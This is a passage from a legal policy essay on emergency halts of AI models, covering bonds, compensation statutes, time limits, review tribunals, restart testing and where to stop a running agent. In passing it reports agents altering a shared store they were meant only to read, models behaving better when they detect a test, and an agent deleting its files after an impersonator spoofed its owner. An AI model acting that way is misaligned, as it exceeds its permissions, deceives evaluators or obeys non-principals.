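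The US federal government and its agencies never have to give security, according to the US Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions*. States have their own rules. In Florida, for example, a judge can decide whether to require a bond from the state, so OpenAI could ask for one if Uthmeier's request succeeds.

*Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, a March 2025 White House memorandum, makes it US policy to demand that people who seek injunctions against the government post security to cover its losses if they later lose the case. Common Cause, a campaign group, objects that this would price public-interest groups out of court. A developer challenging a federal halt could therefore face a demand for a bond, while the agency that halted its model would risk nothing. A large developer could probably pay, but a start-up with one product might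 have to accept the halt.

A developer that sued the US government for damages after a wrongful halt would rarely win. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exclusion applies if the official had a choice to make and it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. A decision to halt a model on disputed evidence would almost always meet both conditions. The developer's best chance would be to show that the official broke a mandatory rule, such as a requirement to run a particular test first, because officials have no discretion to ignore such a rule.

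The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer would find it much harder to win compensation for a two-week halt.

European Union institutions must pay damages for unlawful acts if the rule they broke gives rights to individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused the loss. When officials have wide discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious only if they "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits of that discretion. Even a company that proves a serious breach may recover little. The French manufacturer Schneider Electric claimed about €1.66 billion after the European Commission unlawfully blocked its merger with a rival. In 2009 the Court of Justice agreed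 that the Commission had committed a serious breach, but allowed the company to recover only part of its costs from a second merger review.

### Two statutes that make authorities pay

British food inspectors work under a much stricter rule. Under section 12 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, an officer who is satisfied that a food business poses an imminent risk of injury to health can shut it or stop a process at once by serving an emergency prohibition notice. The officer must then take the matter to a court quickly:

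- The officer has three days, counting the day of service, to apply to a magistrates' court (in Scotland, the sheriff) for an order confirming the closure. If the officer serves the notice on a Monday and makes no application, it lapses at the end of Wednesday.
- The officer must warn the owner at least a day before applying.
- If the officer applies in time, the notice stays in force until the court decides or the officer drops the application.
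- Once the authority is satisfied that the owner has removed the risk, it must issue a certificate within three days, and the closure ends. An owner who asks for a certificate must get a decision within 14 days.

The authority must compensate the owner for any loss from obeying the notice unless it applied within the three days and the court declares itself satisfied that the health risk existed when the officer served the notice. It must therefore pay if it missed the deadline, even if the kitchen was filthy, or if the court finds no such risk, even if the officer acted honestly. An arbitrator settles disputes about the amount. According to the solicitor Suzanne Gallagher, the three-day rule also applies to the similar notices that inspectors serve under hygiene rules, and compensation may be due for those too.

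The court considers conditions on the day of the notice, so an authority does not lose merely because the owner has cleaned up by the hearing. The authority also doesn't have to prove that anyone would have fallen ill.

Section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, as in force at the end of 2017, let an authority serve a notice banning a business from supplying goods for up to six months if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of a safety rule. The notice had to identify the goods, give the grounds for suspicion and explain how to appeal. The authority could not serve a second notice on the same business for the same goods unless a prosecution or forfeiture case was pending.

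The authority owed compensation if the goods had not breached any safety rule and the notice was not due to the claimant's own neglect or default. An authority with reasonable suspicion could therefore be justified in imposing the ban and still owe compensation. Anyone with an interest in the goods could claim, which might include a wholesaler that owned the stock as well as the shop selling it.

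An AI statute could copy either section, but section 12 suits AI better. Section 14 makes payment depend on whether the product broke a rule, so if the government stopped a model that helped people make weapons, the developer could collect compensation as long as the model had broken no safety rule.

Section 12 would need a clearer definition of risk if it were applied to AI agents. A filthy kitchen is risky whether or not a customer gets sick, but a suspected flaw in an AI agent either exists or does not. Suppose the regulator halts an agent because there is a 15 percent chance that the flaw is real, and later tests find nothing. The regulator must pay if "risk" means a real flaw, but not if it means a substantial chance of one on the evidence available at the time. The second meaning is better, as long as the evidence includes what proper inquiries would have revealed.

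These statutes show that legislators can require compensation for the wrongful use of an emergency power. They are weaker evidence that regulators would use a power with that condition against a large AI developer, because closing a restaurant for a few days costs far less than halting a widely used model.

### The $560 million loss

The table shows how these rules would apply to the 14-day halt, assuming the alleged flaw never existed, the developer can prove all its losses, and the applicant can pay. The last two rows also assume that legislators have extended the British statutes to AI.

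| Rule | Most the developer could recover | Condition |
|---|---:|---|
| US federal court, $10 million bond | $10 million (1.8%) | The applicant acted in good faith |
| English undertaking | $560 million | The judge decides to enforce it |
| German strict liability | $560 million | The order was unjustified from the start |
| US federal agency as applicant | Usually nothing | None |
| English public authority | Usually nothing | The judge did not require an undertaking |
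| Food Safety Act rule | $560 million | The authority applied late, or the court found no imminent risk |
| Consumer Protection Act rule | $560 million | The model broke no safety rule and the developer was not at fault |

A small bond is most worrying when the applicant competes with the developer. If a rival would earn $100 million from customers who switched during the halt, it could lose the case, forfeit a $10 million bond, and still be $90 million ahead. A judge should set a rival's bond at the developer's full estimated loss, or at least above what the rival stands to gain.

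High bonds are also expensive for applicants who turn out to be right. If an applicant deposits $560 million for a year and could have earned 4 percent on it elsewhere, the deposit costs $22.4 million, and nobody repays that when the case succeeds. A promise to pay costs nothing unless the applicant loses, so it is the better choice when the applicant is rich, but a deposit is safer when the applicant might be bankrupt by the end of the case.

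None of these rules automatically covers users' losses. In the earlier version of the example, users lose $80 million a day, or $1.12 billion over the 14 days, twice the developer's loss.

### Whether taxpayers should compensate AI developers

A regulator that pays nothing for mistakes may order halts that cost more than they are worth. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that the flaw is real. A 14-day halt would then avert $100 million of harm on average, but it would cost the developer $560 million and have a 99 percent chance of being wrongful. An official who fears blame for a disaster might order it anyway, because the developer bears the loss. If the agency had to pay, the official would have a reason to run another test first.

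Compensation also seems fair when a halt meant to protect everyone turns out to be unnecessary, because one company's shareholders and staff bear the cost. A company that expects compensation for a mistaken halt also has less reason to fight the order in court. And an agency that has to settle compensation claims will learn which of its halts were mistakes, which it might otherwise avoid finding out.

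However, full compensation could deter good halts as well as bad ones. The three-day halt in the earlier example costs the developer $120 million and averts $8 billion of harm if the flaw is real, so it is well worth ordering even if the chance of a real flaw is only 15 percent. But if the agency must compensate the developer whenever there turns out to be no flaw, its expected payout is $102 million. That money comes out of its budget, which doesn't grow when it averts harm. An agency with an annual budget of $100 million would probably leave the agent running.

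Most halts justified by a 15 percent chance that a system is dangerous would later look like mistakes. Out of 100 such halts, 85 would stop a sound system. Under strict liability, the agency would owe $10.2 billion for those 85, even though the other 15 would avert $120 billion of harm. A court can make a patent owner pay whenever the owner loses, because the owner would have kept the profits from winning, but a safety regulator receives no money for the harm it averts.

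Guaranteed compensation would not reward developers for building dangerous models, because a developer whose model really is dangerous would get nothing. Moral hazard is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. But the guarantee could make developers less careful to avoid false alarms. They might, for example, keep poor logs or refuse to let outsiders test their models. It could also make them slow to restore service, since they would be paid for every extra day. On delay, Posner says in Coyne-Delany that a judge can withhold payment from a defendant who failed to limit its own losses. An AI statute could stop compensation on the day when a reasonable developer would have answered the regulator's questions.

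Many taxpayers would also resent paying large sums to some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue of nearly $20 billion in early 2026 came to about $55 million a day, and a company of that size can survive losing a few days' revenue. Its investors can also spread their money across many companies. A start-up whose only product is halted for two weeks may have to close. The case for public money is therefore strongest for small developers and for people who depend on the halted system.

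### Designs between full payment and none

Legislators could limit compensation to halts ordered in bad faith or through unreasonable error. This would protect an agency that acted sensibly on a 15 percent chance but was wrong, while leaving it liable for a halt that no careful official would have ordered. But developers would find such errors hard to prove, as Schneider's small recovery suggests. The sworn record described earlier would help, because a judge could compare the reasons the agency gave on the first day with its files. The law could also treat a serious breach of candour as unreasonable error. If the agency hid a passed safety test that would have changed the decision, it should pay without the developer having to prove a motive.

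A cap protects the budget but favours small claimants, which may be a good thing. With a $50 million cap, the developer in the example would recover about 9 percent of its loss, while a start-up that lost $3 million would recover everything. An agency would also know in advance the most it could owe, which was one of Posner's arguments for capping bonds. The cap should not apply to halts ordered in bad faith, because an official who uses a halt to punish a company might think $50 million worth paying.

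A pool funded by AI companies would spare taxpayers and the regulator's budget, but it would need to be large. A 0.5 percent levy on developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year, less than the cost of one 14-day halt in the example. If compensation were capped at $50 million per halt, the same levy could pay for ten halts a year. Companies could reasonably complain about paying for a rival's losses, but some of them would win customers while the rival was offline.

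A pool gives officials no financial reason to be careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Legislators could restore some of that incentive by charging the agency a small part of each payment, such as the first $1 million. A charge this small would probably not deter an urgent halt, but it would force the agency to explain the mistake to whoever approves its budget. The amount is a guess, and legislators would have to adjust it if officials became reckless or timid.

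A developer that withheld evidence should lose some or all of its compensation. Section 14 already excludes claimants whose neglect or default led to the notice, and the ruling in *Mylan* lets judges reduce an award if the defendant contributed to its own loss. The reduction should match the effect of the missing evidence. If a developer held back logs until day 10 that would have ended the halt on day 3, it should be paid for only the first three days, or $120 million of its $560 million. Omitting a document that would have made no difference should not reduce the compensation. Otherwise the agency could search the developer's files for a trivial omission to avoid paying, much as some defendants search an applicant's papers.

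Users need different treatment because they did not cause the halt, whether or not it was justified. Mance explains that English undertakings to innocent third parties already protect them even if the order against the defendant was right. But after a justified halt, the developer should pay its users, because its dangerous product caused the disruption, and after a wrongful halt the pool should pay. Users such as the accountancy practice that NEPIC describes should not have to wait for a court to decide whether the developer or the pool owes them money, so the pool could pay at once and recover the cost from the developer if the danger proves real.

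Fixed daily payments would avoid the kind of dispute that defeated the Australian government. If 2,000 clinics relied on a halted scheduling agent and the pool paid each of them $1,000 a day, a 14-day halt would cost the pool $28 million. The payments would overcompensate some clinics and undercompensate others, but they could arrive while the clinics were still paying temporary staff to answer the phones. To prevent people from signing up just to collect, the pool could pay only customers who were using the system before the halt.

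Britain may soon have to choose among these designs, because a proposed amendment would let the High Court order compensation after an AI halt. Judges would need guidance on when payment is due, or agencies and developers could not predict the cost. The best starting point is section 12's requirement to justify the halt promptly in court, with compensation if the regulator's evidence did not show a substantial risk when it acted. Capped payments from an industry pool would then keep agencies from basing the decision to halt on what a mistake would cost.

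## Time limits, rapid review and restart

A time limit reduces a developer's losses from a wrongful halt, whereas compensation arrives long after the money is lost. Without a limit, an official can keep a system switched off by doing nothing, and the developer has to challenge the order to get it restored. To extend a time-limited order, the official must gather evidence, write down reasons and usually persuade somebody else before it lapses. A limit also gives an official acting out of spite less time to do damage.

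Even a short halt can be expensive. A halt of ten business days normally lasts two calendar weeks, and would cost the developer in the payment-system example $560 million. Officials may also halt systems more readily if they know every order will end soon. A time limit therefore works best with a review that begins well before the order lapses.

### How long emergency orders last

| American emergency order | First limit | Extension |
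|---|---|---|
| Restraining order made without notice | 14 days | A similar period for good cause, or longer if the restrained party agrees |
| Clean Air Act order | 60 days | 14 days if the government sues, or longer if the court allows |
| Suspension of trading in one stock | 10 business days | None on the same facts |
| Emergency order for the securities markets | 10 business days | Up to 30 calendar days in total, if the emergency continues |

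The restraining order has the strictest follow-up requirements. Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the judge must record the reasons for any extension and hold the preliminary-injunction hearing at the earliest possible time. If the applicant does not pursue the injunction at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the order.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency act against pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The agency must normally go to court, and can issue its own order only if a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people. Until 1990, such an order expired after 24 hours unless the agency sued. Congress then raised the limit to 60 days.

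The EPA used nearly all of that time against Limetree Bay, the Virgin Islands refinery that had sprayed oil on its neighbours. On 14 May 2021, it ordered the refinery to stop, and the government sued 59 days later. The lawsuit extended the order by 14 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay* (2021). On the day of the lawsuit, the company agreed to remove the danger before restarting, install air monitors at nine sites, and give 90 days' notice of any restart. The deadline brought the dispute before a judge, but this was an easy case. According to the department's complaint, the company had told the EPA a day before the order that it was stopping work anyway.

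Some emergency powers have no time limit. *Emergency! But What about Legal Protection in the EU?* (Binder, Karagianni and Scholten, 2018) compared the emergency powers that EU bodies hold over private parties. EU law limited the duration of the European Commission's emergency fishing measures and required the financial authorities to review their orders repeatedly. The regulation that lets the Commission suspend sales of dangerous food contained none of the safeguards the researchers looked for. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits urgent measures to three months.

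### Rolling suspensions in SEC v. Sloan

An agency can get around a time limit by issuing the same order again. In the 1970s, the law let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without notice or a hearing. The SEC considered press releases from a company called Canadian Javelin misleading, and suspended trading in its stock with consecutive ten-day orders from 29 November 1973 to 26 January 1975. Three months later, after Canadian police had begun investigating suspected manipulation of the stock, the SEC issued a second series of 37 orders, which suspended trading until 2 May 1976.

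Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders and argued the case himself. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its power. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the SEC could suspend trading in a stock for at most ten days over a "single set of circumstances", even if it reconsidered the need for a suspension every ten days. In his view, Congress had given the SEC those ten days to prepare slower remedies, such as an injunction. The SEC had argued that injunctions take time and evidence. Rehnquist called this a familiar complaint among agencies and pointed out that the SEC had sought an injunction against the company just as the first series of orders began.

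Justice Brennan agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated the abuse. The SEC had once suspended a stock for 13 years. Its public notices about Canadian Javelin all repeated one standard sentence, except for one issued after Sloan complained. When the SEC finally offered Sloan a hearing, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong without telling him what they were. Brennan warned that the ruling would have no force unless the SEC gave reasons for each suspension.

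Sloan won two years after the last order ended. Courts normally refuse to decide a dispute that is over, as the appeal court did with the first drilling moratorium. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception because orders this short always end before a court can finish reviewing them, and the SEC might well suspend the stock again. Under a short time limit, a halt on an AI model may likewise end before any court has ruled on whether it was lawful, and the agency could then repeat a halt that was unlawful. An AI statute should therefore let the developer continue its challenge after the order lapses.

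### Making renewal harder

*Sloan* left open whether the SEC could issue a second order when it found a second fraud. An AI agency could exploit that gap by calling each new way around a popular model's safeguards a new emergency, and people keep finding them. The SEC's lawyer made a similar argument, telling the justices that the second series of orders had three separate grounds. Rehnquist answered that this still left 34 orders without a ground of their own, and he doubted that the extra grounds would have justified a suspension by themselves. A new order against an AI deployment should likewise require new facts that would justify a halt even if the first order had never existed.

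A complete ban on renewal could force an agency to lift a halt on a system that is just as dangerous as it was on the first day. Justice Blackmun raised this problem in *Sloan* and would have allowed some repeat suspensions in a real emergency, such as when the SEC could not warn the public about a fraud within ten days. The SEC can now extend an order in a market-wide emergency if it finds that the emergency still exists, but only to 30 calendar days in total. An AI statute could let the agency issue one short order on its own authority and require a court to approve anything longer.

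The court should expect better evidence at each stage. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring more for a final order than for a provisional one. An agency that has had access to a model for a month should have repeated the worrying test, tried a different method and examined the developer's fix. Even then, the agency should not have to show that disaster is more likely than not. A developer that withheld its logs should not benefit from the gaps this leaves in the evidence.

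In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a political version of this safeguard for the powers a government takes after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it by another two months would take 60 percent of the votes, the next two months 70 percent, and any later extension 80 percent, so just over a fifth of the legislators could eventually end it.

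Ackerman's scheme might suit a halt on all frontier development, but a single coding agent doesn't warrant a vote of the legislature. For one model, a five-member commission could require three votes for the first order and four for a renewal. Requiring all five would let one commissioner with ties to the developer release a dangerous system.

### How soon the Constitution requires a hearing

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually includes a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that how much process is due depends on three factors: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much a better one would help, and how much the better procedure would burden the government and the public.

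An agency's reason for halting an AI system without a hearing weakens within days. In the first hours, waiting for a hearing could let an attack spread. A week later the system is already off, so a hearing endangers nobody, while the developer's losses keep growing.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave them good reason to suspect him. But state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and it gave the racing board up to 30 days after a hearing to decide. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, so the Court held that the state had denied him due process.

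The Court allowed a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously upheld the law, largely because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a crime.

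When an agency halts a model based on its own test results, no independent body like a grand jury has reviewed the evidence. The agency would therefore find a 90-day wait for a hearing much harder to defend, unless an independent evaluator had confirmed the danger first. The two cases do not set a time limit for AI halts, and legislators can require a faster hearing than the Constitution does.

### Aviation's five-day review

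American aviation law offers a much faster review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately if it finds that an emergency exists. Before 2000, an appeal put an ordinary FAA order on hold, but the FAA could prevent this just by declaring an emergency, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2009). Congress changed the law after the FAA took away the medical certificate of Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly.

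The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, now handles these disputes under a tight timetable. The deadlines come from the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw and from the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* (2026):

- The pilot has 2 days after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review the finding of an emergency.
- The FAA then has 2 days to reply.
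- An NTSB judge rules within 5 days of receiving the request, without a hearing. The order stays in force during this time.
- If the pilot wins, the order is on hold until the appeal against it ends. If the pilot loses, the order stays in force, and the pilot cannot appeal to the board against that ruling.
- The NTSB must complete the hearing on the order itself within 30 days, unless the pilot agrees to a slower timetable.

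The judge can rule within five days because the review is narrow. The judge must assume that the FAA's allegations are true, and decides only whether safety would probably suffer if the pilot kept flying during the appeal. *The “Hoover Dam”*, an article in the aviation publication AVweb, reports that the judge rejected all of the first 24 requests, 6 on procedural grounds and 18 on their substance. When asked what could ever justify granting one, he said it was hard to think of anything.

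Some of those orders may have been justified, so 24 losses do not prove that the review failed, but the individual cases are more troubling. One pilot lost his certificate because of flights about 17 months earlier, and the judge held that a serious matter could be an emergency even if it was not urgent. A flight dispatcher named Baird sent the FAA proof of her training and heard nothing for five months, and then it suspended her. The judge found the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the agency's claim that she could not prove her qualifications.

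The current rule lets the judge consider evidence on whether the emergency finding was appropriate, but the judge still starts by assuming the FAA's factual claims are true. *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* (2012), an article by the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the NTSB kept this assumption because it lacked the resources to hold hearings in the time allowed.

If an AI tribunal also had to assume that the agency's factual allegations were true, it would be nearly useless to a developer who disputed them. For example, if the agency alleged that users could bypass a model's safeguards to attack hospitals, the tribunal would have to accept this even if the developer had blocked the bypass the day before. A five-day review should at least let the developer demonstrate that the bypass no longer works, and the tribunal would need its own technical staff to check the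 demonstration.

### What the reviewer should decide

British law lets a tribunal look at the facts for itself. *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2018, concerned an offshore installation that inspectors visited in April 2013. They concluded that corroded stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck could give way, and served a prohibition notice, which forbids an activity until the company has removed the risk. Chevron later had the metalwork tested for strength, and all of it passed except one panel, which an inspector had damaged with an axe while checking for corrosion.

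The Supreme Court held that an appeal tribunal decides whether the risk really existed when the inspector served the notice, and can use any evidence that helps to answer that question. It rejected the inspector's argument that the tribunal should ignore the tests because nobody could have known the results at that time. The tribunal must respect the inspector's expertise but form its own view. Lady Black added that cancelling a notice implies no criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently with incomplete information. She thought inspectors might be less hesitant if they knew a tribunal could correct their mistakes.

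A court reviews an SEC emergency order on the information the SEC had when it made the order, and can suspend the order only if it finds that the SEC acted arbitrarily or otherwise unlawfully. This protects officials who acted sensibly, but it is a bad way to decide whether to continue a halt on an AI model, because a model that looked dangerous when it was halted may have passed several good tests within days.

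Compensation should depend on the evidence available on the day of the halt, but a judge deciding whether the halt continues should use everything known by the hearing, including whether a fix works. *Chevron* supports a narrower rule, because it concerned the risk on the day of the notice. The developer should also keep an exact copy of the halted version, or nobody will be able to repeat the original test after an update.

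The agency should bear the burden of proof at this hearing, because it chose to act before the facts were settled and a developer cannot easily prove that a danger does not exist. The order should usually stay in force until the ruling. British law sensibly lets an appeal automatically suspend an improvement notice, which tells a company to correct a breach, but requires the tribunal's agreement to suspend a prohibition notice.

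The statute in *Chevron* did not let the inspector withdraw a notice that had taken immediate effect, even if new evidence completely convinced him that there was no danger. A statute on AI halts should let the agency end its own halt on the day it learns that the danger is gone.

### How the 737 MAX returned to service

A halt is harder to end when the danger was real, because someone must decide what repairs are enough. The FAA faced this decision after it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 with an order that had no end date.

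Two crashes had killed 346 people. Investigators traced both to flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in each crash that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing a repair in a simulator found another fault, in the flight-control computer.

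The FAA required Boeing to change the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too high, and never overpowered the pilots. It also required new wiring, revised emergency procedures and simulator training. FAA and Boeing pilots flew certification tests in the summer of 2020, and the FAA published the proposed changes for public comment.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, twenty months after issuing it. Airlines still had to modify each stored aircraft and fly it without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA also continued to inspect and certify each new 737 MAX itself instead of delegating this to Boeing.

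The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models ended with a much simpler version of this process. As Perez recounts, the company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass the government had cited. Access then returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. But Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully sets out when a halted system may resume.

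An AI agency could copy the FAA's sequence, but the diagnosis would be harder. Investigators could trace the 737 MAX's dives to a bad sensor reading, whereas developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves and have to rely on testing its behavior. The agency should first reproduce the failure on the preserved copy, then check that the fix stops it. An independent team should next try variations the developer has not seen, because a classifier trained on one bypass may miss the same request in different words. The team should also check that the fix does not block legitimate work, such as a hospital looking for weaknesses in its own network.

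The number of tests matters too. If the team makes 300 varied attempts to get past the new safeguard and all of them fail, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. But if criminals make 10,000 attempts a day, nearly 100 a day could still succeed. To rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Automated testing makes this feasible, but criminals may use methods that the team never tried.

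The agency should therefore name the required success rate and the kinds of attack when it orders the halt, or as soon as it understands the fault. The developer would know what it had to fix, and officials could not keep adding requirements to delay a company they disliked. They could still add a test if they found a new danger, as the FAA did in the simulator.

Some models behave better when they detect a test, so a halted model that passes its tests should return in a limited release with close monitoring. For example, an agent could return to 1 percent of its customers for two days, then to 10 percent, and be halted again if it repeated the original failure. A developer can update every copy on its own servers within hours, so the process should take far less than twenty months, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

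### If the deadline arrives before the ruling

An automatic lapse could release a dangerous AI model simply because a court or agency was slow. For example, if the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX had lapsed after 60 days with no way to extend it, airlines could have flown the aircraft with the original software from mid-May 2019, before the FAA had found the second fault.

The law can treat delay by the agency differently from delay by the court. If the agency misses its deadline to go to court, the order should lapse, as it does under the Food Safety Act's three-day rule, because otherwise the agency could miss the deadline without consequence. If the agency files on time but the court does not rule in time, the order should continue for a short fixed period, as under the Clean Air Act. A judge on emergency duty could then use the existing evidence to decide whether to extend it again.

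Posner's formula can guide that decision. Suppose the court needs seven more days to rule on the payment-system agent. If the flaw is real, thieves would steal $1 billion in that week. The extra halt would cost the developer $280 million, so the break-even probability is 280 ÷ 1,280, or about 22 percent. A judge who puts the chance of a real flaw at 15 percent should let the order lapse. If the agent has failed two independent tests and the chance is 77 percent, the judge should extend the order.

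A statute can set conditions for restarting a system after a halt lapses. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a stock listed on an exchange resumes trading automatically when a suspension ends. For a stock traded outside the exchanges, a broker must meet regulatory requirements before quotation can resume. An AI statute could similarly require the developer to file its test results and a signed explanation of its fix before it restarts the system. The developer could do this without waiting for the court.

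Once a developer publishes a model's learned parameters, anyone can copy them, and a later ruling cannot undo the release. A ban on publishing them should therefore last until the court has ruled, even if the developer can reopen the service on its own computers in the meantime.

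## Keeping an order narrow and protecting people who depend on the system

A ban on publishing a model's learned parameters prevents an irreversible step but leaves the service running. An order like this is proportionate, meaning that it passes three tests:

- It suits the danger, so obeying it would actually reduce the harm.
- It is no wider than necessary, because no milder measure would work about as well.
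- The harm it causes is not out of scale with the harm it prevents.

Suspending a chatbot fails the first test if the only danger is weapon instructions that users have already saved. Shutting down a clinic's scheduling agent over a few double bookings could fail the third test, even if nothing milder would fix the problem.

Florida's request to stop OpenAI from building new models will have trouble meeting the second test. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* that the request followed a lawsuit over a mass shooting allegedly connected to ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, it is a good reason to ban dangerous users sooner or to change how ChatGPT responds to talk of violence. The attorney general would still have to explain why those measures would not be enough.

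### A ladder of measures

Officials have several options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | A fault the developer is willing and able to fix | Any harm before the developer acts |
| Account suspension | Misuse by known users | The same people under new names, or others who know the method |
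| Throttling, which limits how much the system can do in a given time | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass fraud | Harm that takes one request, such as a weapon recipe |
| Disabling one capability | Harm that needs a particular tool, such as web access | Harm by another route |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A fault that a recent update introduced | Older faults, including any that the update had fixed |
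| Full shutdown | New output from every copy the developer controls | Copies that other people hold, and actions already taken |

An official can skip steps or combine them, for example by suspending forty accounts and disabling web access for everyone else.

Sometimes an order need only delay an agent's actions, not halt them. Perez suggests requiring an interval between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect, so that a person can intervene. A bank might hold the agent's transfers for an hour, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a week. A delay would hardly affect an agent that runs a monthly payroll, but it would make a share-trading agent useless.

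In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily restricted its work on Astra, a model it was still developing, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Perez recounts that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

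Posner's formula can help a judge choose between a narrow order and a broad one. In the payment-system example, a full 14-day halt costs the developer $560 million and averts $10 billion of harm if the flaw is real. Suppose cutting off only the agent's access to payments would cost $56 million and avert $9 billion. The narrow order is worth making if the chance of a real flaw is above 0.6 percent. The full halt costs another $504 million and averts another $1 billion. Because the formula counts the developer's loss only if there is no flaw, the full halt is worth the extra cost if the chance of a flaw is above 504 ÷ 1,504, or about 34 percent. A judge who puts the chance at 15 percent should choose the narrow order, and one who puts it at 77 percent should order the full halt.

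### Six places to stop an agent

An AI agent combines a model, which writes instructions, with an ordinary program that carries them out. Different companies often run the model and the program. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt a running agent. The table shows what an order to whoever controls each place would achieve.

| Site | Who usually controls it | Effect of an order | Main weakness |
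|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Stops new output | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools and services | Business using the agent | Cuts off a tool, such as email | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The program's server | That business or a cloud company | Stops the program | Somebody can restart it elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running |
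| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds computing power | Export controls govern who gets chips, not how they use them |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Turns off the equipment | The cut may corrupt the logs |

Suppose a shipping company's AI agent starts sending false invoices. If a court orders the model's provider to switch off the model, thousands of other businesses lose it too, and the agent may still send the 500 invoices in its queue. If the court instead orders the shipping company to turn off the agent's server and cancel its email password, the invoices stop and no other business is affected. But that order is useless if the shipping company is behind the fraud, or if the agent is also running somewhere else. The court would then need to order the provider to block that customer and the cloud company to find the other copy.

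A halt at any of these sites does not undo messages already sent, payments already completed or records already altered. The order should therefore specify who must warn the people who received the invoices.

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that the list is incomplete. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to be able to read but not change. An order that named only the usual sites would have left that channel open. Perez recommends that orders identify the activity to be stopped, which would let engineers close a channel the official did not know about.

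He found no AI law in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed agent runs on. He would let the responsible agency give emergency orders to the companies that control this infrastructure. He would also require that, before deployment, everyone needed to carry out a halt agree on a plan. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

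Whoever receives an order also has to check that it is genuine. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A criminal with a forged halt order could disable a hospital's agent in the same way. A person should verify the order through a separate channel rather than rely on the agent's judgment.

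### Hospitals, banks and other dependent users

A halt can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a bank that uses a model to detect fraud will miss more fraud while the model is off. An abrupt stop can also be dangerous. Cutting power to a chemical plant mid-reaction may cause an explosion, so American workplace law provides for an orderly shutdown even when a court halts work because of imminent danger. If an AI agent runs a water-treatment plant, an operator should take over the valves before anyone disconnects the agent.

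A continuity exemption lets essential users keep using a system for a limited time after everyone else has lost access. Whether this is safe depends on the danger. If a model helps strangers make weapons, a hospital can probably go on using it to summarise patients' notes. But if a model has a flaw that lets criminals into payment systems, exempting banks would leave the flaw in place where it could do the most damage. The banks would need a substitute, such as an earlier version without the flaw or staff to approve each payment.

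An exemption works only if the developer can tell which customers qualify. In June 2026, Anthropic could not tell its customers apart by nationality. Developers should keep an up-to-date list of essential users and practise restricting service to them. The list should be short, because attackers would try to take over exempt accounts.

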